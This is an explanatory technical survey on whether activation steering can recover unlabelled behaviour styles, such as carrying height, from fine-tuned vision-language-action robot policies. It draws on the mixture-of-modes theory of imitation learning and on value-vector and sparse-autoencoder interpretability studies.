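# Recovering unprompted behaviours from fine-tuned robot policies by steering their internal activations

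## Robot policies, instructions and steering

A robot policy is a model that turns what a robot observes, usually camera images and its joint positions, into the robot's next movements. Many recent policies also take a written instruction. Policies learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of the task, usually with a person at the controls. These recordings differ in ways that nobody writes down. For example, one operator may lift an object high while another keeps it just above the table. Activation steering changes a network's behaviour by altering its internal values while it runs, without changing its weights. It might be able to make a robot reproduce those undescribed differences on demand.

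Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) set up such a case in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. They recorded 75 demonstrations of an arm putting a toy penguin in a basket, carrying it low in 25, at medium height in 25 and high in 25. All 75 had the same instruction, "place penguin in basket". To make the trained arm carry the penguin low, an operator could try adding the word "low" to the instruction, though no instruction in that dataset contained it. The operator could also look inside the network for something that represents "low" and amplify it. Amplifying it might work because these policies come from language modelling.

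### From images and words to movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) begins as a vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes in images and text and produces text. *OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced a widely used open-source VLA, describes three parts that most recent VLMs share. A visual encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, a projector maps those vectors into the input space of a language model, and the language model (the "backbone") processes image patches and words as a single sequence. The network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) by training on images and text from the internet.

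At each step, OpenVLA outputs seven numbers that describe how the arm's hand should move. To fit these into a language model, its developers took the range of each number in the training data, trimmed the extreme 1% at either end, and divided the rest into 256 equal bins. They gave each bin a token, overwriting the 256 least-used tokens in the model's vocabulary. The network then trained on about 970,000 robot demonstrations, still predicting the next token, but with only the action tokens counting towards the training loss. The trained model outputs each movement as seven tokens from the same vocabulary as its words. The method of reading a network described below depends on this shared vocabulary.

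Binning works poorly for fast control. In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) found that it takes 700 tokens to represent one second of two-armed shirt folding at 50 commands per second. Neighbouring commands at that rate are nearly identical, so a network can get a low training loss by repeating the last token, and the policies they trained with binning made no progress on the task. *FAST* instead compresses the movement before turning it into tokens. The policy predicts an action chunk, a short run of future actions, and a discrete cosine transform rewrites each dimension of the chunk as a sum of slow and fast waves. Rounding sets most of the small coefficients to zero, and byte-pair encoding, the method many language models use to build their vocabularies, packs the rest into tokens. This reduces the second of shirt folding to 53 tokens. The slow waves come first in the sequence,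 so the first few tokens largely determine the overall shape of the movement. π0-FAST is the VLA that uses this scheme.

The original *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) outputs actions as continuous numbers rather than action tokens of this sort. It adds an "action expert" to PaliGemma, a VLM with 3 billion parameters. The action expert is a separate set of 300 million weights that handles only the robot's state and actions. It starts with random noise in the shape of a whole chunk of 50 actions. At each of ten steps, it estimates which way to shift the chunk so that it becomes a plausible movement given the images and instruction. The final chunk then goes to the robot. This technique is called flow matching, a variant of the diffusion methods behind image generators.

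In these two designs, an intervention in the backbone affects the arm through different routes. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) explains that the action in a token-based VLA depends on the backbone's final layer, whereas an action expert can also draw on the backbone's intermediate layers. In π0.5, the successor to π0, the action expert attends to the backbone but the backbone does not attend to the action expert, so information passes only from the backbone to the action expert (*π0.5*, 2025). Later experiments also use a third design. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) keeps OpenVLA's backbone but replaces the output layer with a small network that produces continuous actions directly.

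The choice of output also seems to affect how closely a policy follows instructions. When Pertsch and colleagues trained both versions of π0 on DROID, a large and varied collection of robot recordings, the flow-matching version often ignored the instruction, while the token version followed it more closely. They left the explanation to future work. This is only one comparison on one dataset, but it is a reason not to assume that a VLA follows its instructions, even ones it was trained on.

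### Imitation, fine-tuning and LoRA

All of these models learn by imitation. At each moment of a demonstration, training adjusts the weights to make the demonstrator's next actions more probable, given the current images and instruction. There is no reward, and the objective has no explicit term for height or speed. If a demonstrator carries the penguin low, training on that recording teaches the model to carry it low.

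Training usually comes in stages. Black and colleagues pretrained π0 on more than 10,000 hours of robot data and then fine-tuned it, that is, trained it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task, using anything from 5 hours to more than 100. They wanted pretraining data to show many ways of doing each task, so that the robot could recover from mistakes, but fine-tuning data to show "a consistent and fluent strategy". By that standard the 75 penguin recordings are unusual fine-tuning data, because they were deliberately varied. A pretrained policy can also make many movements before fine-tuning, so if the arm later carries something low, that movement may not have come from the 25 low demonstrations.

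Fine-tuning every weight of a model with billions of them is expensive. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices beside it, so that the layer computes with

W′ = W + BA,

where B has only r columns and A only r rows. With r = 32, *OpenVLA* reports training 1.4% as many parameters as full fine-tuning and reaching a success rate of 68.2% against 69.7%. Each figure rests on 33 trials with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the experiment could not have detected a modest difference. Training the last layer alone managed 30.3%, which suggests that the adaptation has to reach deeper into the network. It would be a mistake to read 1.4% as a small change in behaviour. The original weights survive intact in the file, but the robot runs on the sum, and whether the concepts from pretraining keep their old effects under that sum is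 something only an experiment can settle.

### Reading a layer as words

Inside the backbone, each position in the sequence has a vector of activations that passes from layer to layer. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, which is why researchers call the running total the residual stream. Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions, and the rest comes from a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately.

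Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, took the feed-forward layer apart in ordinary language models. Its output is a weighted sum,

FFN(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ.

The value vectors v are part of the trained weights and don't change with the input. The coefficients m depend on the input x and determine how strongly each value vector contributes. A small language model has tens of thousands of value vectors, but only a few contribute much for any given token.

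A value vector v has the same dimensions as the residual stream. The model makes its prediction by comparing the final residual stream with a stored vector e_w for every token w in the vocabulary, and the same comparison also works on v alone. Adding mv to the stream multiplies the unnormalised probability of w by exp(m e_w · v), so when m is positive, v most promotes the tokens with the largest e_w · v. For one value vector in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, these tokens include "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

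To test how often the lists are meaningful, Geva and colleagues had graduate students look at the top 30 tokens of 120 value vectors from GPT-2 and mark any pattern that covered at least four tokens. The students tied about 37% of the tokens to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors with matching statistics, which shows how readily people find patterns in lists of words. The relative gap was larger for patterns of meaning, as opposed to grammar or the like, at 24.9% of tokens against 4%. The lists therefore capture something real, but most of the top tokens in GPT-2 remain unexplained.

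To use this, they picked ten value vectors whose lists contained words such as "safe" and "thank", fixed their coefficients at 3, and ran GPT-2 on 1,225 prompts chosen because they tend to draw toxic text. The share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, as its perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3 (lower is better).

Häon and colleagues applied the method to VLAs. Because action tokens are in the same vocabulary as words, a value vector's list can contain either or both. But a list headed by "low" in a robot is weaker evidence of what the vector does than a list headed by "coffee" in a language model, partly because "low" can also describe prices or volume. The list also shows only which tokens the vector would promote if the model produced a token from that vector alone. A VLA produces movements rather than the word "low",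 so any connection between the word and a movement must come from training.

### Steering and the random-vector control

In its general form, activation steering replaces an activation vector h with

h′ = h + αv,

where v is a direction that is supposed to stand for a concept and α sets how hard to push. A negative α pushes away from the concept. The direction can be a value vector, or researchers can fit one to examples of the behaviour. It can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many. Whatever the source of v, the weights stay fixed, and removing the added term restores the original policy.

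Häon and colleagues choose a handful of value vectors vᵢ and replace their input-dependent coefficients mᵢ with a constant α. This shifts the feed-forward output by the sum of (α − mᵢ)vᵢ over the chosen vectors, so it is still addition to the residual stream, but the size of the shift varies from moment to moment. A vector contributes nothing to the shift if its coefficient already equals α, and a great deal if its coefficient was strongly negative.

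If the steered arm carries the penguin lower, the direction may have worked because it represents "low", or any change of that size to the activations might have had the same effect. A policy with scrambled activations might well move sluggishly or fail to lift properly, and either would look like success if the request was for low or slow movement. In the random-vector control, researchers therefore repeat the intervention with the same number of randomly chosen vectors at the same strength. If these lower the arm just as much, the meaning of the original vectors doesn't explain the effect. The control is weak if the random vectors are shorter or sit in layers with less influence on the output, and the result from a single random set could be unrepresentative by chance.

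### What a steered movement can show

A low carry under steering invites the conclusion that the policy learned it from the demonstrations and kept it in reserve. Four different claims are in play here, and for the penguin task they come to this:

- The data contain the behaviour. Anyone can check this by watching the 25 low recordings.
- The policy can produce it. In at least some runs, the trained arm carries the toy low in the way the recordings show. Training does not guarantee this, since a policy could end up carrying at medium height every time.
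- An instruction calls it up. Adding "low" to the instruction reliably lowers the carry.
- Steering calls it up. Changing the activations lowers the carry while the instruction stays the same.

From here on, a latent behaviour is one that the policy has learned but that the available instructions do not reliably produce. Recovery means steering that selects such a behaviour from what the policy learned in fine-tuning. The last claim on the list can be true without recovery, because the low movement could come from pretraining or be a side effect of disturbance. The claim can also be false because nobody has found the right direction, even if the policy carries objects low quite often without steering.

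Measuring any of this takes many rollouts, which are single runs of a policy on a task. A rollout is a closed loop in which each action changes what the cameras see next, so a small early change to the activations can lead to a different trajectory or a missed grasp. Much of the testing takes place in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks. Pertsch and colleagues average over four of its suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and 10). The 10 suite, also called LIBERO-Long, is a set of ten long tasks.

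The usual score is the success rate, the share of rollouts in which the robot completes the task. Some groups give partial credit instead. Black and colleagues scored table clearing by the fraction of objects that ended up in the correct bin, so their scores can't be compared directly with strict success rates. Neither measure shows how the robot moved. If a penguin reaches the basket, the rollout counts as a success however high the robot carried it. A test of steering therefore needs a separate measurement, such as the highest point the hand reached, along with the success rate to show whether steering makes the robot fail more often. Robot trials are slow, and ten per condition is common. At a true success rate of 70%, ten rollouts give a standard error of about 14 percentage points, which is large enough to hide a serious loss of reliability.

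## What a policy learns from demonstrations that vary without labels

The 75 penguin recordings come in three styles, low, medium and high, and all of them have the same instruction. Let z stand for the style, o for what the robot observes and l for the instruction. The actions in the data then follow the distribution

π(a | o, l) = Σ_z p(z | o, l) π(a | o, l, z).

The weight p(z | o, l) is the share of style z among the recordings that match this observation and instruction. The other factor describes what a demonstrator using style z does next. The training data include o, l and a but not z, so the policy has to fit the whole sum without labels showing which term each action came from. An operator can later elicit the low carry only if the trained policy still has a separate term for it.

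Researchers call such separate clusters of actions "modes" and data with several of them "multimodal", which here has nothing to do with combining images and text. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) notes that modes can arise because experts have different styles, because several choices are equally good, or because something that affected the demonstrator doesn't appear in the robot's observations. It cites *InfoGAIL* (2017) on these causes, but the problem is older. The 2026 paper's standard example is a robot arm that can reach the same point with its joints in quite different positions, for which it cites a work from 1994.

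### Averaging the styles or keeping them apart

The simplest way to train a policy is to have it output one action and penalise the squared distance to the recorded one. If the same observation comes with several different actions, their average has the lowest expected penalty. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) gives an example in which some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, and the learner steers between the two routes and crashes.

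Datres and colleagues built four navigation tasks with between 2 and 16 valid routes, and trained policies to output a whole path from a single image. The averaging policy failed on all four. It also failed every time on a physical surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways. Another policy in that test converged on one of the two grasps during training and still succeeded 85% of the time. Averaging can therefore make a policy fail, while losing one of the demonstrated styles may hardly affect its success rate.

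A token-based VLA outputs a probability for every bin, and training raises the probability of the bin that the recording contains. The loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often each bin occurs, so the policy can put a third of its probability on each of three distant bins and almost none in between. This also requires an output that can have several peaks. If a policy can only output a single bell curve, maximising likelihood centres the curve on the average of the recorded actions.

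Flow matching, the method behind π0's action expert, has a squared error in its loss and can still keep styles apart. Training draws random noise x₀ and a recorded action chunk x₁, and picks a point on the line between them, x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁. The network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recording. Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues (2026), in *When One Step Is Enough*, give the loss as

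E ‖v(x_t, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖².

The best prediction at any point is the average of x₁ − x₀ over all the pairs whose lines pass through that point. At t = 0 the noise gives no information about which recording it is paired with, so the average covers every style. As t grows, x_t lies closer to some recordings than to others, and the average narrows towards one style, which depends on the starting noise. *MARS Policy* (2026) attributes flow matching's ability to produce several modes to this random start.

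The number of steps also matters. A perfectly trained network that covered the whole distance in one step would output x₀ + (E[x₁] − x₀) = E[x₁], which is again the average.

The output also has to change quickly somewhere between the starting points that lead to a low carry and those that lead to a high one. Datres and colleagues prove that a smooth map from noise to actions can give substantial probability to only a limited number of well-separated modes. A network can reach more modes if some noise produces movements that belong to none of them. On the two navigation tasks with 16 routes, their flow-matching policy found all or nearly all of the routes but succeeded in less than half of its attempts. Such in-between movements would do little harm with carrying heights, because the arm would just sometimes carry the toy at a height that nobody had demonstrated.

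Earlier methods often represented the style explicitly in the policy. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. *Learning latent plans from play* (2020) and the later method ACT condition the actions on a learned latent plan, which serves as z. Behavior Transformers (2022) sort actions into discrete groups, and Diffusion Policy (2023) turns random noise into an action sequence step by step. *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (2023) recommends diffusion particularly for real datasets from multiple demonstrators.

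Datres and colleagues show that to reproduce K equally common modes without error, an explicit z must carry at least log K of information about the action beyond what the observation supplies. For three heights, that is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. They conclude that ACT's default training penalty on this information is likely to produce a policy with only one mode.

### Three heights worked through

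Suppose the demonstrators carried the penguin at exactly 10, 20 and 30 cm, with 25 recordings at each height. These heights are invented for illustration. Suppose also the scenes look alike and the policy chooses a height once per rollout.

A policy trained on squared error outputs the mean height, (10 + 20 + 30)/3 = 20 cm, every time. This looks like a copy of the medium recordings, but the policy has no separate low or high carry. If the medium recordings were left out of training, it would still output 20 cm, a height nobody had demonstrated.

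A policy that has learned the mixture gives each height a probability of one third. Which heights appear in its rollouts depends on how it turns these probabilities into an action. Sampling produces all three heights in roughly equal numbers, though in ten rollouts there is about a 5% chance that at least one never appears. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. If the probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, it produces the same height in every rollout, even though the policy has learned the other two almost equally well.

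If the favoured height is 20 cm, this policy appears to behave the same as the one that averages. We can tell them apart only by sampling from this policy or reading its probabilities.

Greedy decoding also favours a consistently demonstrated style over a more common but more varied one. For example, if 25 low carries all fall into one bin and 40 high carries are spread evenly over five bins, each high bin holds only eight recordings, so the policy carries low.

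### Why the instruction cannot select a height

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For style and instruction it is

I(Z; L) = H(Z) − H(Z | L),

where H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. Three equally common styles have H(Z) = log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. With one constant instruction, reading it removes none of that uncertainty, so H(Z | L) is also 1.58 and the mutual information is zero. If each instruction named its style, H(Z | L) would be zero and the mutual information would be the full 1.58 bits. (A later section covers what happens when people do label the variation.)

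The 75 fine-tuning recordings therefore contain no evidence connecting any word with any carry height. If an operator later adds "low" to the instruction, the word can get its meaning only from pretraining. Fine-tuning might strengthen, weaken or distort the word's effect, but it would not teach the policy to associate "low" with the low carry rather than the high one.

Training on these recordings also does not push the policy to use the instruction, because a network that ignored it could fit them equally well. Larger datasets can have the same weakness even when their instructions vary. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes robot datasets in which the task can be inferred from the image, so the instruction adds no information and the trained policy relies on vision alone.

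*ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measures this by estimating I(A; L | S), how much the instruction reduces uncertainty about a policy's action in a given state. Across several VLAs and training sets, the estimate correlated at 0.74 with how often the policy completed a new task after the instruction changed mid-run. In the penguin data, I(A; L | S) is zero in every state. The trained policy could still have a value above zero, but only because of what it learned before training on this data.

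### Why a high carry stays high

With a constant instruction, the mixture weights depend only on the observation, and Bayes' rule gives p(z | o) ∝ p(z) p(o | z). In the invented example, each style has a weight of one third while the hand is near the table. At 10 cm, the low recordings turn sideways towards the basket and the rest keep rising. A hand still rising at 15 cm matches the medium and high recordings, so each has a weight of one half. At 25 cm, only the high recordings match. The policy can continue a high carry without remembering an earlier decision, because the raised arm already looks like part of one.

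The policy now makes a series of choices rather than one. If it samples, one third of the rollouts stop rising at 10 cm, half of the remainder stop at 20 cm, and the last third reach 30 cm, matching the recordings. With greedy decoding, the policy never carries low, even though it has learned the low carry at its correct frequency, because two thirds of the recordings keep rising at 10 cm. An action chunk long enough to cover the whole lift would restore the single three-way choice, so chunk length can affect which behaviours stay hidden.

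The averaging policy also changes. At 10 cm, it outputs a blend of "up" and "sideways", so in closed loop it moves diagonally and will not necessarily settle at 20 cm.

Chen and colleagues provide the closest experimental evidence for this persistence, although they changed tasks rather than styles. They tested three VLAs on the Goal suite of LIBERO: OpenVLA-OFT (the OpenVLA variant with continuous actions), MolmoAct and π0.5. All three completed over 90% of the tasks when the instruction stayed the same. When the instruction changed partway through, the success rates on the new task were 25%, 30% and 40%. Switching worked mainly early in a rollout and became much less reliable later. Some of the failures may have occurred because the new task was hard to finish from an unfamiliar position. But the robots also often carried on with the old task, which fits a policy that relies more on camera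 images than on the instruction.

If styles behave the same way, the timing of steering should matter. Before the lift, when the styles are about equally likely, a small change to the activations could determine which one the policy follows, and the movement might then continue in that style after steering stops. Late in a high carry, the same change would have to outweigh camera images that show the arm is already high.

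### When the scene determines the style

The weights can be uneven from the start of a rollout. Suppose an operator records every low carry in the morning with the basket on the left, and every high carry in the afternoon with the basket on the right. The basket's position then predicts the height, and a policy that uses it gets a lower training loss. Moving the basket later would change the carry height without anyone editing the instruction or the activations. The same could happen with two operators who carry at different heights, if one tends to put the toy nearer the edge of the table.

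Shuffling the recording order removes the obvious patterns, but a network can still rely on much smaller details. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so an ordinary dataset stores each observation with a single continuation. Such data fit a demonstrator who has several options at every moment just as well as one who has no options and whose choice depends sharply on small differences in the scene.

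One experiment tested whether a diffusion model learns one kind of valid action for each observation or all of them. In this artificial task, each observation consisted of 16 random numbers, only one of which mattered, and an action was valid if it fell into any of four intervals. When trained on 1,000 observations with one action each, the model reproduced only one interval per observation, and drawing 100 samples instead of 10 barely helped. With the same number of examples divided into 10 observations with 100 actions each, the model spread its output evenly over all four intervals. Data with one action per observation matched this result only at 100,000 examples. The penguin recordings contain many camera frames but only 75 separate choices of height, so they are probably closer to the case with one action per observation. A pretrained VLA may treat similar scenes as more alike than this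 small model did, which would help it learn the variation.

A policy's behaviour can vary between rollouts even when details of the scene determine which mode it follows. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared a flow-matching policy with a deterministic one, which always gives the same output for the same observation. They used *Franka Kitchen*, a simulated benchmark where demonstrators do household subtasks in different orders. The two policies varied the order of subtasks to a similar degree, and the deterministic policy did so because its observations differed. Ten rollouts that show three different heights are therefore weak evidence that a policy has learned a mixture, unless all ten start from the same scene.

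This also complicates steering. If the policy has learned to associate the low carry with a basket on the left, steering might lower the arm by changing how the network represents the basket. The policy would still have learned the movement in fine-tuning, but the steering direction would not represent "low".

### Do trained policies keep their modes?

LIBERO scores are weak evidence about whether keeping modes apart matters, because the benchmark's demonstrations rarely contain more than one mode. Datres and colleagues estimated how many distinct continuations the demonstrations contain for similar observations, and got between 1.01 and 1.03. The same estimator correctly recovered 2, 4 and about 16 on their artificial tasks. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on all 130 LIBERO tasks, once with flow matching and once with squared error, and the two versions scored similarly. On the 10 suite,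 flow matching succeeded in 81.6% of rollouts and squared error in 78.0%; on the Spatial suite, squared error was slightly ahead, at 97.2% against 95.8%.

A policy can rarely or never produce one of two behaviours even when its demonstrations contain both equally often. Zhang and colleagues tested this in Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The block started half a turn from its goal, so turning it clockwise or anticlockwise worked equally well, and every training batch paired each demonstration with its mirror image. Across ten separately trained copies of Diffusion Policy, an average of 97.6% of rollouts went in the policy's more common direction, and eight of the ten policies never went the other way in 50 attempts. The more common direction varied between training runs. On a physical humanoid that could pick up an object with either hand, the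 trained policy used the same hand every time.

When Zhang and colleagues calculated the ideal noise-removal step directly from the recorded actions, sampling with it produced both directions in roughly equal numbers. The data and the sampling method could both support two modes, but the trained network lost one. So sparse data, which Pan and colleagues blame for the one-sided Push-T policies they also saw, can't be the whole explanation for Zhang's result. Zhang and colleagues suggest that randomly pairing noise with actions during training makes it hard for the network to learn where the two directions separate.

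Changing the starting noise would not have restored the lost direction. From 256 starting points, the calculated version reached 174 distinct recorded movements, while the trained networks reached only 2.6 on average. Zhang and colleagues restored the direction by matching each action chunk with nearby noise during training, which raised its share of rollouts from 2.4% to 35% with no loss of performance. On another task, the same change restored a mode that had been absent from every rollout, but the mode succeeded only 40% of the time. These results do not test whether steering the original policies' internal activations could have revived the lost direction. Still, a mode can disappear from rollouts because the network barely learned it, and steering would then have little to recover.

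A policy can keep several behaviours instead of collapsing to one. *DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025) describes a diffusion policy whose behaviour was spread fairly evenly over its options, though these were different tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, rather than ways of doing one task. The method of generation alone doesn't determine whether a policy collapses. In a comparison on Push-T in *IMLE Policy* (2025), flow matching averaged the modes, while Diffusion Policy kept both in the centre and leaned towards one near the edges.

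Sujit and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for VLAs. They ran the same trained flow-matching policies, including π0.5, with several steps and with a single step, and found that a single step gave less diverse trajectories. A setting changed after training can therefore hide some of the variety that a policy has learned. The success rate may not change when this happens. On LIBERO's 10 suite, π0.5 succeeded in 94.4% of rollouts with either number of steps. Even if one perfect step gives an average, some variety can remain, because the average is taken separately for each observation and observations differ between rollouts.

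Further training with reinforcement learning, which uses reward instead of demonstrations, can remove modes that imitation preserved. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) describes an obstacle-avoidance task in which it raised success but eliminated the alternative routes, probably because it favoured shorter ones. *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made the behaviour of VLAs less diverse overall, although their successful behaviour became more diverse. A penguin policy rewarded for finishing quickly could lose its high carry, since lifting the toy to 30 cm takes longer than lifting it to 10 cm.

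## Which concepts survive fine-tuning and stay connected to action

Suppose the fine-tuned penguin policy did learn a separate low carry. An operator can call it up by amplifying "low" inside the network only if the network still represents "low" after training on robot data and that representation still affects how the arm moves. Training might leave the concept intact but stop it from influencing the arm, or it might keep a direction that moves the arm but change what that direction represents.

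For small changes, the effect on the action of a value vector v with coefficient m is roughly

Δa ≈ J(mv),

where J describes how sensitive the action is to each component of the residual stream at that layer. Fine-tuning can change v itself, the inputs that make m large, or J, which depends on the rest of the network. An instruction influences the policy partly by changing coefficients like m. Steering sets m by hand, so it could work even after the instruction has stopped having any effect, provided that Jv still corresponds to the right movement.

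### Words that remain in the value vectors

Häon and colleagues first compared the value vectors v in π0 with those in PaliGemma, the VLM it starts from. PaliGemma's large vocabulary makes single tokens easier to interpret than those of OpenVLA's language model. They sampled 180 vectors per model, 10 at random from each of the 18 layers. Following Geva and colleagues, they looked for a pattern shared by at least 4 of each vector's top 30 tokens. They called a pattern non-semantic if a shallow rule explained it, such as words starting with the same three letters. One PaliGemma vector promotes "mouse", "keyboard" and the French "clavier". After robot training, one π0 vector promotes "tough", "strength" and "strongest", and another promotes given names such as "javier" and "jorge".

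The two models had similar rates of patterns overall and of semantic patterns. The semantic rate is more informative because a vector full of action tokens also counts as having a (non-semantic) pattern, so a network could swap many of its words for action tokens without lowering the overall rate. If about half of the vectors have a pattern, the difference between two samples of 180 has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The comparison therefore rules out a collapse of word-like structure but not a modest loss, and it could easily miss the loss of one concept such as "low".

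Häon and colleagues also counted action tokens among the top 100 tokens of each vector. These were most common in the final layer but made up at least a few per cent in every layer, both in OpenVLA and in the model they call π0. (The original π0 has no action tokens, so this was probably π0-FAST.) They conclude that VLAs work on the action from the earliest layers, rather than handling the task first and control afterwards. They say in their introduction that less than 25% of neurons are "rewired for action prediction", but the paper doesn't explain how they got this figure.

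Some vectors promote both words and actions. One π0-FAST vector has "slow", "slowly" and four action tokens among its top ten tokens, and an OpenVLA vector has one action token among several spellings of "up". Such a vector could plausibly connect a word with a movement. However, each π0-FAST action token stands for a compressed piece of an action chunk, so someone would have to decode the four tokens to learn whether they produce slow movements.

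### Before and after fine-tuning on DROID

The comparison with PaliGemma covers the change from a VLM to a general robot policy. To study later fine-tuning on a particular dataset, Häon and colleagues compared the base π0-FAST with a version fine-tuned on DROID. They counted how often each token appeared among the value vectors' top tokens, and used a two-proportion z-test to find the tokens whose frequency had changed most. Almost all the most significant changes were in action tokens. The base model's vectors were spread fairly evenly over the action tokens, while the fine-tuned model's were concentrated on some of them.

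Words changed much less. Häon and colleagues took the 200 most frequent tokens in DROID's instructions and found that they appeared, on average, 1.2 times as often in the fine-tuned model's top-100 lists. The average z-score was 1.0, and a single token would normally need about 2 to count as significant. The typical change is therefore weak evidence by itself, but most tokens moved in the same direction. Häon and colleagues suggest that reading instructions during training may help keep these words in the value vectors, even though the model never outputs them.

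If they are right, "low" doesn't benefit in the penguin policy, because its fine-tuning instructions never include the word. DROID is also far larger and more varied than the penguin data, which consists of 75 recordings of one task, so its effect on the value vectors may be a poor guide to the effect of the penguin data.

### What counting tokens cannot show

A value vector's list is the same whether or not the policy uses the vector, so an unchanged list doesn't show that the concept still matters. If a value vector has no effect on the action tokens, the training loss produces no gradient to change it, so it stays about where pretraining left it. We would therefore expect to find familiar words in the vectors whether or not the policy still relied on them. The slight rise in DROID's instruction words is some evidence that training did act on them, but it doesn't show whether they affect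 the arm.

Häon and colleagues acknowledge that the counts don't prove a causal link, so they ran the steering experiments described in the next section. They also leave open whether fine-tuning makes pretrained concepts harder to reach. In their experience, the meaning of a value vector can shift between models and tasks, so a vector aligned with "up" in one setting may behave differently in another.

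### General and memorised features

The activations of a running policy offer another kind of evidence. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, recorded activations from two versions of π0.5, one fine-tuned on LIBERO and the other on DROID, and from an OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO's Goal suite. For each layer they studied, they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which computes

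z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x)), x̂ = W_dec z.

Here x is the normalised activation vector and x̂ is its reconstruction. TopK keeps only the k largest entries (100 of 2,048 in π0.5's backbone), and ReLU sets any negative entries among them to zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction in the residual stream.

Swann and colleagues call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, across many episodes. They call it memorised if it responds to a specific episode, scene or narrow variant of a task. Memorised features can still be easy to interpret. Most features in these models were memorised, yet the researchers could match 95 of the 120 features they inspected by hand to an identifiable event or visual state.

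To sort thousands of features, they labelled 15 general and 15 memorised examples for each dataset and fitted a classifier. For LIBERO it is

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The share of episodes in which the feature is ever active is c. Within those episodes, o is the average number of times it switches on, a is its average peak strength, and r is the average length of an active stretch as a fraction of the episode.

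In an invented example, a grasping feature appears in 99% of episodes and switches on twice in each, peaking at 0.5 and staying on for a tenth of the episode each time. It gets a probability of 0.83. Another feature with the same peak, which appears in 5% of episodes and stays on for 80% of each of those episodes, gets 0.10.

By this method, 2.6% of the features in π0.5's backbone were general after fine-tuning on LIBERO, averaged over four layers, and 10.8% were general after fine-tuning on DROID. For OpenVLA on the Goal suite, the figure was 0.4%. Swann and colleagues conclude that larger and more varied fine-tuning data lead to a larger share of general features. This is plausible, since DROID had 1,545 distinct tasks in their data and LIBERO had 130. The size of the difference is less certain, because each dataset has its own classifier and the Goal result comes from a different model.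 The classifiers' near-perfect accuracy on labelled examples probably overstates how well they sort the unlabelled features, because the labelled examples excluded ambiguous cases.

Swann and colleagues also examined π0.5 at several points during fine-tuning on DROID. The median P(general) was 0.190 after 10,000 steps and 0.181 after 30,000, then stayed about level up to 90,000. It was 0.206 in another version that used knowledge insulation, which keeps the action expert's training from degrading the backbone's representations. These differences are small, and Swann and colleagues say the results only weakly support using the measures to track generality during training.

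None of these figures directly measures how much survived from the VLM. A general grasping feature could have formed during robot pretraining, and a word that the policy still represents might never be active in LIBERO's scenes, so the SAE could not learn it. Value vectors can reveal such a word, but they can also reveal words that the policy never uses. Swann and colleagues also had far less data than is usual in SAE research on language models, so some of the memorisation may come from the SAEs rather than the policies.

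### Which features move the arm

Besides classification, Swann and colleagues added a feature's direction to the backbone of π0.5 during LIBERO rollouts, at every token position from the tenth timestep to the end.

One of the features is normally active when the hand is above an object and about to grasp it. Amplifying it on three tasks made the arm approach the object and hover there without picking it up. Another feature is active while the arm carries an object, and more strongly active near the destination. Amplifying it made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, and in one task the arm pushed the basket out of the way. At least some internal features of a fine-tuned VLA therefore affect movement in the way their activity suggests.

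However, these features mark stages of a task, while an operator who wants the robot to carry objects low needs a feature for how it carries them. Steering by stage also prevented the robot from finishing the task in these examples, because it kept hovering.

The classifier could easily misjudge a feature for style. Suppose a feature is active only during the carrying half of each of the 25 low penguin recordings, so that it appears in a third of the episodes and switches on once in each. If its peak is 0.5, the LIBERO formula gives it a probability of 0.16, and the classifier would count it as memorised even though it represents exactly what the operator wants. Swann and colleagues note a related error, in which features that seem general are classified as memorised because they are active in so little of the dataset.

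Memorised features may therefore be a reasonable place to look for latent behaviour. Amplifying some of them pushed the robot in a particular direction, while amplifying others seemed to reproduce behaviour from the training episodes. Reproducing that behaviour is closer to recovery than making the arm hover, if the policy could not make the same movements before fine-tuning.

Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, later applied the same four measures to three VLAs and four world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. They added three measures of how a feature relates to future states and actions, and divided general features into reactive ones, which describe the present, and predictive ones. They classified 67% of π0's features for current images as memorised, compared with 64% of π0.5's and 99% of X-VLA's. No more than 1.2% were predictive in any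 of the three VLAs.

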